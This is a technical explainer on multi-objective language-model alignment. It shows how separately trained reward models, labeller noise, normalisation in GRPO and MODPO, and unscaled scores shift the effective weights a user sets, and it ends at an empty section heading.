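# How combining learned reward models distorts the preference weights a user sets

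## The weights a user sets and three ways they can be lost

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model towards several goals that conflict. A developer may want answers that are both helpful and harmless, or summaries that are both good and short, and different users want different mixtures. Developers usually express a mixture as a list of weights, which are non-negative numbers, one per goal, that sum to one. Most often, a developer picks the weights before training and gets one model for each list. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) instead puts the weights in the prompt, so that a request opens with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a single model has to serve every mixture. In both designs, the user expects the weights to control the model's behaviour. Several steps lie between the weights and the behaviour: human comparisons, learned scoring models, a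 sum of their scores and a training algorithm. The weights can change at any of these steps.

A user of a Reddit post summariser might set stated weights of 80 to 20 for quality (coherence, accuracy and coverage) and conciseness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on these two goals in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Human annotators had compared two summaries of the same post for quality, while the shorter summary always won on conciseness. In 60% of the 92,858 examples, the summary that won on quality was the longer one. No model can therefore satisfy both goals on most of the data, and the weights determine which goal takes priority.

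Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often do not know how they want to weight honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a given prompt, such as a request for advice on a sensitive political topic. Suppose, though, that the user of the summariser does know, and wants an 80 to 20 weighting.

### From pairs of summaries to a reward model

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so developers collect comparisons between answers. Each item of preference data contains a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ that a judge preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the judge rejected. In practice, labellers often rank four to nine answers to a prompt, and the developer splits the ranking into pairs (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

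When there are several goals, developers commonly collect a separate label for each. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that a judge asked for one overall verdict on a fast option and a safe one may rationally decline to choose, and that the standard model of preference data doesn't allow that reply. Separate labels avoid this problem by postponing the trade-off until someone sets the weights. They also keep goals distinct that a single label would blur together. Wang and colleagues recount a 2022 study in which Anthropic, an AI developer, found that a scoring model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and that one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance on helpfulness.

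The standard model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A reward model is a network that learns to output such scores. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

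$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Multiplying every score by a constant does change the fit, because larger gaps imply more lopsided choices. The size of a gap therefore measures how reliably judges pick one answer over the other, not how much anyone cares about the difference. This distinction matters when two sets of scores are added together.

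### Adding the scores and training on the sum

The summariser now has two reward models, one for quality and one for conciseness. Linear scalarisation turns their scores into one number:

$$r_w(x,y) = 0.8\, r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + 0.2\, r_{\text{concise}}(x,y)$$

In a hypothetical example, a long summary scores 2.0 for quality and −1.0 for conciseness, while a short one scores 1.0 and 1.5. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness, the weighted sums are 1.4 and 1.1, so the long summary ranks higher.

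Training then changes the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. The objective, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write it, has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_w(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before this stage of training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the KL strength $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Developers include the penalty because reward models are approximations. Without it, a policy trained to maximize their scores loses variety and drifts towards answers that score well but read badly.

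In theory, the problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r_w/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two summaries above, whose sums differ by 0.3, training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the long one by about 20, while training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies them by only 1.35. Depending on $\beta$, the same 80 to 20 weights can therefore barely change the reference model's probabilities or reverse which answer is more likely.

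The weights should lead to a point on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes from which a policy cannot gain on one goal without losing on another. Lee and colleagues restate a classical guarantee that a policy which maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive lies on this front. If some other policy did better on one goal and no worse on the rest, its weighted sum would be higher, and the first policy would not be the maximum. When the scores in the sum are learned, the guarantee applies only to the front defined by those learned scores, and the KL penalty generally keeps the trained policy a little short of it. The guarantee also does not determine where on the front the policy lands.

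Weights of 80 to 20 make one point of quality worth four points of conciseness. Training keeps giving up conciseness as long as losing four points of it gains more than one point of quality. The levels of quality and conciseness that the model ends up with, its outcome trade-off, depend on both this exchange rate and the shape of the front. People sometimes misread the 80 as the percentage of attainable quality that the model will reach.

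### Two training algorithms

Much of the evidence concerns two ways of carrying out the training. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of answers, scores them, and computes for each answer an advantage, which states how much better it did than the rest of the group. In the usual form,

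$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ its standard deviation. If four summaries of one post have weighted sums of 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 1.0, the standard deviation is about 0.29, and the advantages are roughly 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, by an amount that grows with the advantage.

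Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the reward model out altogether. Their method (DPO) runs the exact solution above backwards: if the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the policy's own log-ratio where the Bradley–Terry loss has a score gives

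$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

and the policy trains on the preference pairs directly. A method that does this for every goal, with no explicit reward model anywhere, is a reward-free method.

The simplest way for such a method to apply the weights, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline called DPO loss weighting, is to multiply the quality loss by 0.8 and the conciseness loss by 0.2 and add them. If the longer summary in a pair won on quality, that pair's contribution to the combined loss is lowest when the policy's implied chance of preferring the longer summary is exactly 0.8. This holds whether that summary was much better or slightly better, and whether it was ten words longer or two hundred. The weights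 apply only to which summary won on each objective, whereas in the sum of rewards they set how much conciseness could make up for a given loss of quality, so the size of each gap mattered.

### The charge against reward models

In an abstract posted in February 2026, Chen and colleagues write that existing multi-objective methods often rely on explicit reward models, "introducing additional complexity and distorting user-specified preferences". Their own method uses no explicit reward model and limits how far a correction for conflicting goals can favour a goal the user gave a low weight.

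They make this criticism but do not test it. Their experiments compare the new method with two other reward-free methods, AMoPO and DPO loss weighting. No run in the comparison trains on a weighted sum of reward-model scores, so evidence on whether such training departs from the user's weights has to come from other work.

The word "distortion" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the objective, the training update or the finished model's behaviour, and a method can avoid distorting one of these but still distort another. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues also use the word for the effect of an earlier technique for reconciling conflicting updates, which involves no reward model. They write that when this technique is applied to language models, it can over-correct towards the less-preferred goal, "distorting the intended trade-off".

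### Is the objective the sum the user meant?

Suppose the conciseness reward model gives scores four times as large as before, in the same order. The long summary now gets −4.0 for conciseness and the short one gets 6.0. The weighted sums become 0.8 for the long summary and 2.0 for the short one, so the short one wins even though the user changed nothing. In the original units, quality now has a weight of 0.8 × 1 and conciseness has a weight of 0.2 × 4, so they count equally. These are the effective weights, which describe how much each goal counts in what training optimises after accounting for the scale of the scores.

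This kind of stretching can happen without any mistake by the developer, because each reward model fits its own data and nothing ties the two scales together. The length rule always labels pairs consistently, so the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the conciseness scores spread further apart. Annotators disagree about quality, which keeps the quality scores closer together.

A hand-written reward can also have badly chosen units, but the person who writes it can see the units and fix them. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, train a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid engine on six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and nitrogen oxide emissions. They divide each cost by a fixed reference value for the machine before applying any weights, so a weight of 0.2 has a definite meaning.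 Summary quality has no such reference value, and until someone supplies one, the meaning of the summariser user's 80 to 20 weighting is not fully settled.

### Does each goal influence the update in proportion to its weight?

Now suppose the units are right. For one post, GRPO samples summaries that are about equally good but differ greatly in length, so the quality scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the conciseness scores a standard deviation of 4. In the weighted sum, quality contributes a spread of 0.8 × 1 and conciseness a spread of 0.2 × 4. Conciseness therefore accounts for as much of the difference between advantages as quality does, with a quarter of the weight. If all the sampled summaries tie on quality, quality has no effect on that update, whatever its weight.

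Normalising each reward within the group before applying the weights restores the proportions, so quality contributes 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, as stated. But dividing by the spreads changes the sum. Measured in the original scores, the update now increases a mixture of 0.8 ÷ 1 to 0.2 ÷ 4, or about 94 to 6. Rownak and colleagues prove the general form of this result and summarise the dilemma as "Each placement preserves one object and distorts the other." The spreads also shift as the policy learns, so the effective weights drift during training.

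Their subject is engine control, but the algebra uses only averages and standard deviations, so it applies unchanged to summaries. Their recommendation to weight first and normalise afterwards applies less well, because it relies on their costs already sharing a common scale, and scores from separately trained reward models may not share one. Earlier papers on GRPO with several rewards recommended the opposite order so that a reward with a wide spread would not dominate the others. Which order is faithful to the user's weights depends on whether the user meant them as exchange rates between scores or as shares of influence over training.

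### Does the outcome trade-off move when the weights move?

A user who raises the weight on quality from 50 to 80 wants better summaries, but may not get them even when the update treats the goals in proportion to their weights. *GDPO* (2026), which presents a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward before weighting it, reports that changing the weights does not always change behaviour as intended when one goal is much easier than the others. The model often maximises the easy goal regardless of its weight. We would expect this if the model gives up little to earn the easy reward, since any positive weight then makes that reward worth earning.

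Lee and colleagues describe a failure with a different cause. Their model receives the weights in its prompt, so the developer must train it on many different weights and choose which ones. Concentrating training on intermediate weights was enough for harmlessness against helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour against helpfulness. Training on weights near the extremes restored the front with the rewards and the form of the sum unchanged, so the collapse came from the choice of training weights.

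Even with perfect optimisation, the outcome may not change smoothly as the user changes the weights. If the front has a straight stretch, the maximum of a weighted sum stays at one end for a range of weights, then jumps to the other. A weighted sum can also miss the points inside a dent in the front, as Chen and colleagues note. Rownak and colleagues cite a result that policies which act at random don't lose these points, and language models do sample their answers. Mixing two policies can reach every point on the line between their outcomes, which replaces the dent with a straight stretch. A KL penalty makes the jumps less abrupt.

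The reverse case is easier to overlook. With the stretched conciseness scores, stated weights of 50 to 50 act as 20 to 80, 80 to 20 acts as 50 to 50, and 90 to 10 acts as 69 to 31. Raising the weight on quality still favours quality, and a developer who trains at many weights and plots the results will see an orderly curve. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, correctly scaled scores would give the same curve with the same end points, because rescaling only changes which stated weights produce each point. An orderly curve is therefore not evidence that the stated weights act as the user intended. A user who wanted the effect of 80 to 20 would have to set the weights to about 94 to 6.

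## Proofs about scale: how separately trained reward models reset the weights

A short proof shows why a stretched reward model turns stated weights of 80 to 20 into 50 to 50. Write $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ for the weighted sum of scores. For any one prompt, the training objective rearranges into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

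where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It doesn't depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy.

Now let the learned model for goal $i$ return $a_i r_i + b_i(x)$. Here $r_i$ is the score in the units the user had in mind, $a_i$ is a positive factor that stretches or shrinks it, and $b_i(x)$ is an offset that moves every answer to prompt $x$ by the same amount. The offsets multiply all the probabilities for a prompt by one common number, which $Z(x)$ then divides out. Zhou and colleagues restate the general result from the DPO paper: two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same human choices and have the same best policy. The factors $a_i$ do not cancel. Collecting them gives

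$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\sum_i \tilde w_i r_i/\tilde\beta}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{a_i w_i}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad \tilde\beta = \frac{\beta}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

The $\tilde w_i$ are the effective weights. Training on the learned scores with the stated weights gives the same best policy as training on the intended scores with the effective weights and a KL strength of $\tilde\beta$.

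If the scale is 1 for quality and 4 for conciseness, multiplying stated weights of 0.8 and 0.2 by these scales gives 0.8 for each. The effective weights are therefore 50 to 50, and the KL strength falls from $\beta$ to $\beta/1.6$. In the earlier example, the long summary led the short one by 1.0 on quality and trailed it by 2.5 on conciseness. At $\beta = 1$, correctly scaled scores multiply the odds in favour of the long summary by 1.35, while the stretched scores multiply them by 0.30.

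If every reward model has the same scale, the relative weights stay the same and only the effective KL strength changes. If the scales differ, the effective KL strength also varies with the weights. A developer might train a series of models at one value of $\beta$, moving from all quality to all conciseness. With scales of 1 and 4, the effective KL strength falls from $\beta$ to $\beta/4$ across the series, so the models that favour conciseness can also move further from the reference model. Correcting the stated weights to 94 to 6 restores the intended balance but leaves the effective KL strength too low, so the developer must also raise $\beta$ by about 18%.

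This result gives one precise meaning to the distortion that Chen and colleagues object to. It applies to the objective and its exact solution. Real training stops short of that solution, so experiments are needed to measure how closely a trained model follows the effective weights.

### Labeller agreement sets the scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of labellers prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a certain difference in quality and a certain difference in conciseness matter equally to the user. If 70% of labellers pick the better summary on quality and 95% pick the shorter one on conciseness, the score gaps are 0.85 for quality and 2.94 for conciseness. Equal weights on quality and conciseness then have the effect of about 22 to 78, and weights of 80 to 20 have the effect of about 54 to 46.

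Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this to the labellers. In their account, each answer has a fixed utility, each labeller adds a personal bias, and the labeller picks whichever total is higher. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with spread $s$, the chance of choosing the first answer is $\sigma\big((u_1-u_2)/s\big)$. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore learns $u/s$, the utility divided by the spread. In the formula for the effective weights, $a_i$ is $1/s_i$, so each goal's weight is divided by the noise in labellers' judgements of it. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their proof assumes noise of a standard size, so it doesn't put two models with different labeller noise on a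 common scale.

Without noise in the comparisons, nothing would fix the reward's scale. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of each kind can reveal about a reward. Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, so multiplying the reward by any positive number fits them equally well. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise of a known strength also reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward, because labellers make more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

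At the other extreme, if a goal's labels are random, they split 50 to 50, so the log-odds are zero and the goal has no effect, whatever its stated weight. Zhou and colleagues' method needs at least one set of preference pairs, and where they have none, they deliberately label pairs at random. This adds a dummy goal that leaves the trained model unchanged.

Knowing the agreement rates isn't enough to correct the weights. High agreement can mean that labellers are consistent, or that the answers they compared were far apart. In a worked example with normally distributed utilities, Sun and colleagues show that the share of correct labels depends on the product of labeller ability and answer diversity, rising from 67% to 84% when that product becomes about 3.2 times as large. Which of the two has grown matters for the weights, because more consistent labellers stretch the scores for the same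 pair of answers, while more varied answers add pairs that really are further apart. A developer who divided by the log-odds of agreement would correct for both, including the differences that are real.

Data cleaning can also change a reward model's scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which three to five annotators judged most pairs. Raw agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.489. The team kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. These steps make the labels more reliable, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on them should also learn wider gaps between the scores of better and worse responses. If a developer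 cleans the quality data this way but not the conciseness data, the effective weights move towards quality.

### When one answer always wins

The summariser's length rule labels every pair consistently, so a wider gap between conciseness scores always lowers the loss. A gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.049 on a pair, and a gap of 6 gives 0.0025. The scale of the scores therefore depends on whatever stops the gap from growing, such as the end of training or a regularisation penalty on large parameters or scores.

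A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. We add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and find the gap that minimizes the loss for quality labels with 70% agreement and for conciseness labels with 100% agreement. The first row of the table repeats the earlier case for comparison.

| Conciseness labels | Penalty λ | Quality gap | Conciseness gap | 50:50 acts as | 80:20 acts as |
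|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% agreement | none | 0.85 | 2.94 | 22:78 | 54:46 |
| Always agree | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.36 | 19:81 | 49:51 |
| Always agree | 0.001 | 0.84 | 5.25 | 14:86 | 39:61 |
| Always agree | none | 0.85 | no limit | towards 0:100 | towards 0:100 |

Reducing the penalty tenfold hardly changes the quality gap, because disagreement among labellers already limits it. But the conciseness gap grows by more than half, so if a user weights quality and conciseness 80 to 20, the effective weights move from about even to 39 to 61. A developer could make this change to improve the reward model's accuracy without looking at the preference weights.

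Overfitting can inflate the noisier goal as well. Sun and colleagues point out that typical datasets compare each answer only once. A large enough network can memorise those single labels as if they were certain, and the quality gaps then grow past the 0.85 that the real disagreement supports. This might bring the two scales closer together, but nothing ensures that they reach the right ratio.

Even with undistorted probabilities, large reward gaps are hard to measure. An error of one percentage point in the estimated agreement changes the estimated gap by about 0.05 when agreement is near 70%, by about 0.2 near 95%, and by far more as agreement approaches 100%. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing answers with fairly similar rewards.

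The usual tests of reward models would not reveal differences in scale. The benchmark in *HelpSteer2-Preference* counts how often a model scores the better answer higher, and rescaling the scores does not change that count. The best model there gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on the benchmark's answers, while models trained to predict human ratings typically stayed within the rating scale of 0 to 4.

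### The same factor in multi-objective DPO

Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) to avoid reinforcement learning. It takes preference pairs for one goal, $k$, and reward models for all the others. Solving the formula for the best policy for $r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{w_k}\,\mathbf{w}_{-k}^{\top}\big(\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y^+) - \mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

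where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of pairs for goal $k$ and the subscript $-k$ stands for all the other goals. The last term is the margin. It raises or lowers the lead that the policy must give the preferred answer, depending on how the two answers compare on the other goals.

Take quality as goal $k$, with a reward model for conciseness. At the minimum of the loss, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice on quality. Multiplying through by $w_k = 0.8$ and rearranging gives

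$$\beta\,\Delta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = 0.8\,\Delta r_{\text{quality}} + 0.2\,\Delta r_{\text{concise}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers. This is the weighted sum again. Offsets cancel because the margin is a difference, and a conciseness model stretched by 4 turns 80 to 20 into 50 to 50, just as before. Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same best policies as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and it follows that MODPO shares this error. The scale of the quality term also still depends on how consistently labellers chose, although nobody trained a quality reward model. Removing an explicit reward model therefore doesn't remove its scale factor.

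Zhou and colleagues' experiments on long answers to questions mixed several units. The relevance and factuality rewards gave +1 for each part of a sentence without an error and −1 for each part with one. The researchers combined each reward with preference pairs for overall quality, whose implied scores are log-odds. A weight in that experiment sets how many error-free sentence parts make up for a given change in the odds of human approval. Few users would have that rate in mind when they choose a weight.

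Chen and colleagues criticise MODPO on other grounds, writing that it needs separate reward models for different weights. But Zhou and colleagues describe training the margin reward models once and reusing them for every set of weights. The loss function supports this, because the weights are applied outside the reward models. The developer has to retrain only the language model for each set.

### Offsets return with minimums and thresholds

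The offsets cancel only because the scores are added. Some developers instead take the lowest of several scores, so that an answer has to do well on all of them. The long summary scored 2.0 for quality and −1.0 for conciseness, and the short one scored 1.0 and 1.5. The minimums are −1.0 and 1.0, so the short summary wins. If 5 is added to both conciseness scores, the conciseness model fits its data equally well, but the minimums become 2.0 and 1.0, and the long summary wins.

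Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem when combining several reward models for the same goal. They write that statistics such as the median and minimum are "meaningless" if each model has its own offset for each prompt. For each training pair, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. This fixes the offset but doesn't limit the gap between the two scores, so the models' scale factors remain.

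Thresholds have the same weakness. A rule that accepts only answers with a harmlessness score above zero could be strict on one prompt and lax on another, depending on the offsets. With the penalty in place, zero is roughly the average score of the answers that labellers compared for that prompt, so if all of them were harmful, an answer could pass by being less harmful than the rest. Models trained on ratings of single answers avoid the problem, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, because each rating fixes the absolute level of the score.

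### How much rescaling can repair

If the scales of reward models differ by a constant factor, a developer can correct for this exactly by measuring the scales and dividing by them. Subtracting a model's average score and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same result whether or not the original scores were multiplied by 4. Several recent methods do this. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward with the mean and standard deviation from a separate set of data. *ORPG* (2026) calibrates helpfulness and safety scores with fixed statistics from a held-out part of the training data, and *MPO* (2025) normalises three publicly available reward models during training. A difference in scale alone is therefore not a reason to give up reward models.

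The repair has to use the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. If a developer pools answers to many prompts, the standard deviation also includes the offsets, which had been harmless until then. Suppose scores for both goals have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, but the conciseness offsets have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. The pooled standard deviation for conciseness is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.2$, and dividing by it makes weights of 80 to 20 act as about 93 to 7. Normalising within each group of sampled answers during training is a different operation and has its own effects on the update.

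A factor that varies by prompt is harder to remove. Labellers may agree about conciseness on simple posts and disagree about it on complicated ones. Suppose the conciseness scale is 1 on half the prompts and 7 on the rest. Dividing by the average of 4 makes weights of 80 to 20 act as 94 to 6 on the first half and 70 to 30 on the second, and no other constant gets both right. A better correction would need extra labels, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows. When a reward model also learns how noisy each answer's score is, preference pairs can't determine the scale, because multiplying all scores and noise levels by the same number fits the pairs equally well. The paper sets the scale with labels that record whether each answer is above each of two fixed quality thresholds. A developer with several goals would still have to decide how the thresholds for one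 correspond to those for another.

Non-linear errors change the weights even within a single prompt. If the learned score is some increasing function $g_i(r_i)$ of the intended one, the slope of that function takes the place of $a_i$, so the effective weight depends on where the answer lies on the curve. Suppose the conciseness score follows the intended one until a summary is fairly short, and then rises only a quarter as fast. Stated weights of 80 to 20 are accurate at first but act as 94 to 6 once the policy writes short summaries. Increasing transformations of the individual rewards can change how their sum ranks answers, although they don't change which answer scores highest on a single reward. Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order therefore holds when a developer picks the highest-scoring answer on one reward, but not when rewards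 are summed.

A calibration also describes only the answers it was measured on. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, changing only the random seeds. At every size, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 sampled answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue. The reward models disagreed even more as a policy was trained on one of them. Scales measured on the reference model's answers may therefore not hold for the trained policy's answers.

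Some developers avoid Bradley–Terry scores by training on ratings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained one model to predict human ratings of several attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. A user then sets a direction such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, which rewards helpful answers and penalises long ones. The units come from the rating instructions instead of labeller noise, so a user can find out what a point means. The user still has to decide whether one point of helpfulness is worth as much as one point of verbosity.

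### A weight needs a range

Decision analysts studied this problem long before language models. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. The most common model in the field, as Parnell and Trainor (2009) explain in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, is

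$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $x_i$ is how an option performs on measure $i$ and $v_i$ converts that performance into a value. This has the same form as linear scalarisation. Analysts usually set $v_i$ to 0 at the worst level under consideration and 1 at the best. The value of one natural unit, such as a word saved, is then the weight divided by the range.

Suppose the available summaries run from 20 to 60 words, and a user values the full improvement in quality four times as much as the full cut in length, so the weights are 80 to 20. If the summaries instead run from 20 to 180 words, the range is four times as wide, and the weights must change to 50 to 50 to keep the value of each word the same. A user who leaves them at 80 to 20 unintentionally cuts the value of a word relative to quality to a quarter of what it was.

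Swing weighting includes each measure's range in the question. The analyst asks the decision-maker to imagine every measure at its worst level and to say which one they would most like to move to its best. That swing might get 100 points, and the others get points relative to it. If quality gets 100 and conciseness gets 25, dividing by the total of 125 gives weights of 80% and 20%. Parnell and Trainor quote a 1976 version of the question from Keeney and Raiffa, who asked whether someone would rather improve one set of attributes or another from worst to best. Analysts can instead ask directly how important each measure is, but Parnell and Trainor write that "there is no mathematical definition" of the weights this produces. They add that students who say they understand swing weights still go back to judging importance by intuition.

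Experiments suggest that people rarely correct for the range themselves. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, set out the critics' case that importance weights ignore the range and so cannot match standardised scores. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the weights people gave when asked directly about importance did not change with the range. One defence of importance weights is that people may have a plausible range in mind and sensibly ignore small changes to the options in front of them, but this helps a developer only if the developer knows that range.

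A user who asks for "80% harmless, 20% helpful" is giving importance weights without specifying the worst and best answers, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural end points that could supply them. The user may therefore not have chosen an exchange rate between the two scores, which weakens the claim that reward models distort the request. The scale factors still do harm because they set that rate without anyone being told. If a developer retrains one reward model on cleaner labels, the same request can produce different behaviour.

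Shen and colleagues estimate the weights from a user's choices between pairs of outputs instead of asking for numbers, using the scores of the reward models that will later apply. This largely corrects for constant scale factors, because if one model's scores were four times as large, a weight a quarter of the size would explain the same choices. The choices determine only the ratio of the weights to a temperature, which measures how random the choices are, so Shen and colleagues fix the overall size by making the weights sum to one. The pairs must also vary in how they trade off the goals. If the better summary is always longer by an amount proportional to the quality gap, the choices cannot show how much of the user's preference is for quality and how much is for length.

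## Proofs about the training update: why the more variable reward counts for more

The scale factors in the formula for the best policy change the target of training. Training moves toward that target through many small updates, each based on a handful of answers sampled from the current policy. Several recent proofs show how much each goal influences an update, and when performance on a goal can get worse despite its large weight.

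### Each reward's share of the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse GRPO when a developer adds several rewards together. They calculate how closely each reward correlates with the advantage across the answers to one prompt. To get the advantage, GRPO shifts the summed reward and divides it by a positive number, and neither operation affects a correlation. The result is therefore the correlation between one reward and the sum:

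$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ among answers to the prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. The theorem assumes infinitely many answers per prompt. Real groups are finite, so sample statistics replace the true ones and the correlation varies from group to group.

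Ichihara and colleagues give all rewards equal weight, but extending the result to stated weights takes one step, because a weight of $w_i$ multiplies a reward's standard deviation by $w_i$. For uncorrelated rewards,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{w_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}$$

Their illustration uses two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If these are quality and conciseness, equal weights give them correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Weights of 80 to 20 give 0.62 and 0.78, so conciseness still has more influence. The correlations are equal at about 83 to 17, and quality's correlation is four times that of conciseness only at about 95 to 5.

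The more variable reward counts for more because the rewards are summed, not because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlations are the same in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but skips the division. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) make a related observation in *CorrGRPO*. All the answers in a group share one divisor, so the division doesn't change the ratio between the stated weights, and one point of quality still adds four times as much to an answer's advantage as one point of conciseness.

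Whether the larger influence of conciseness is a distortion therefore depends on whether a point on each scale means what the user thinks it means. If it does, conciseness should matter more when the sampled summaries differ more in length than in quality. If the conciseness model's scores are stretched, the high correlation is the scale error described earlier, appearing in a single update.

### When the group's spread cancels a weight

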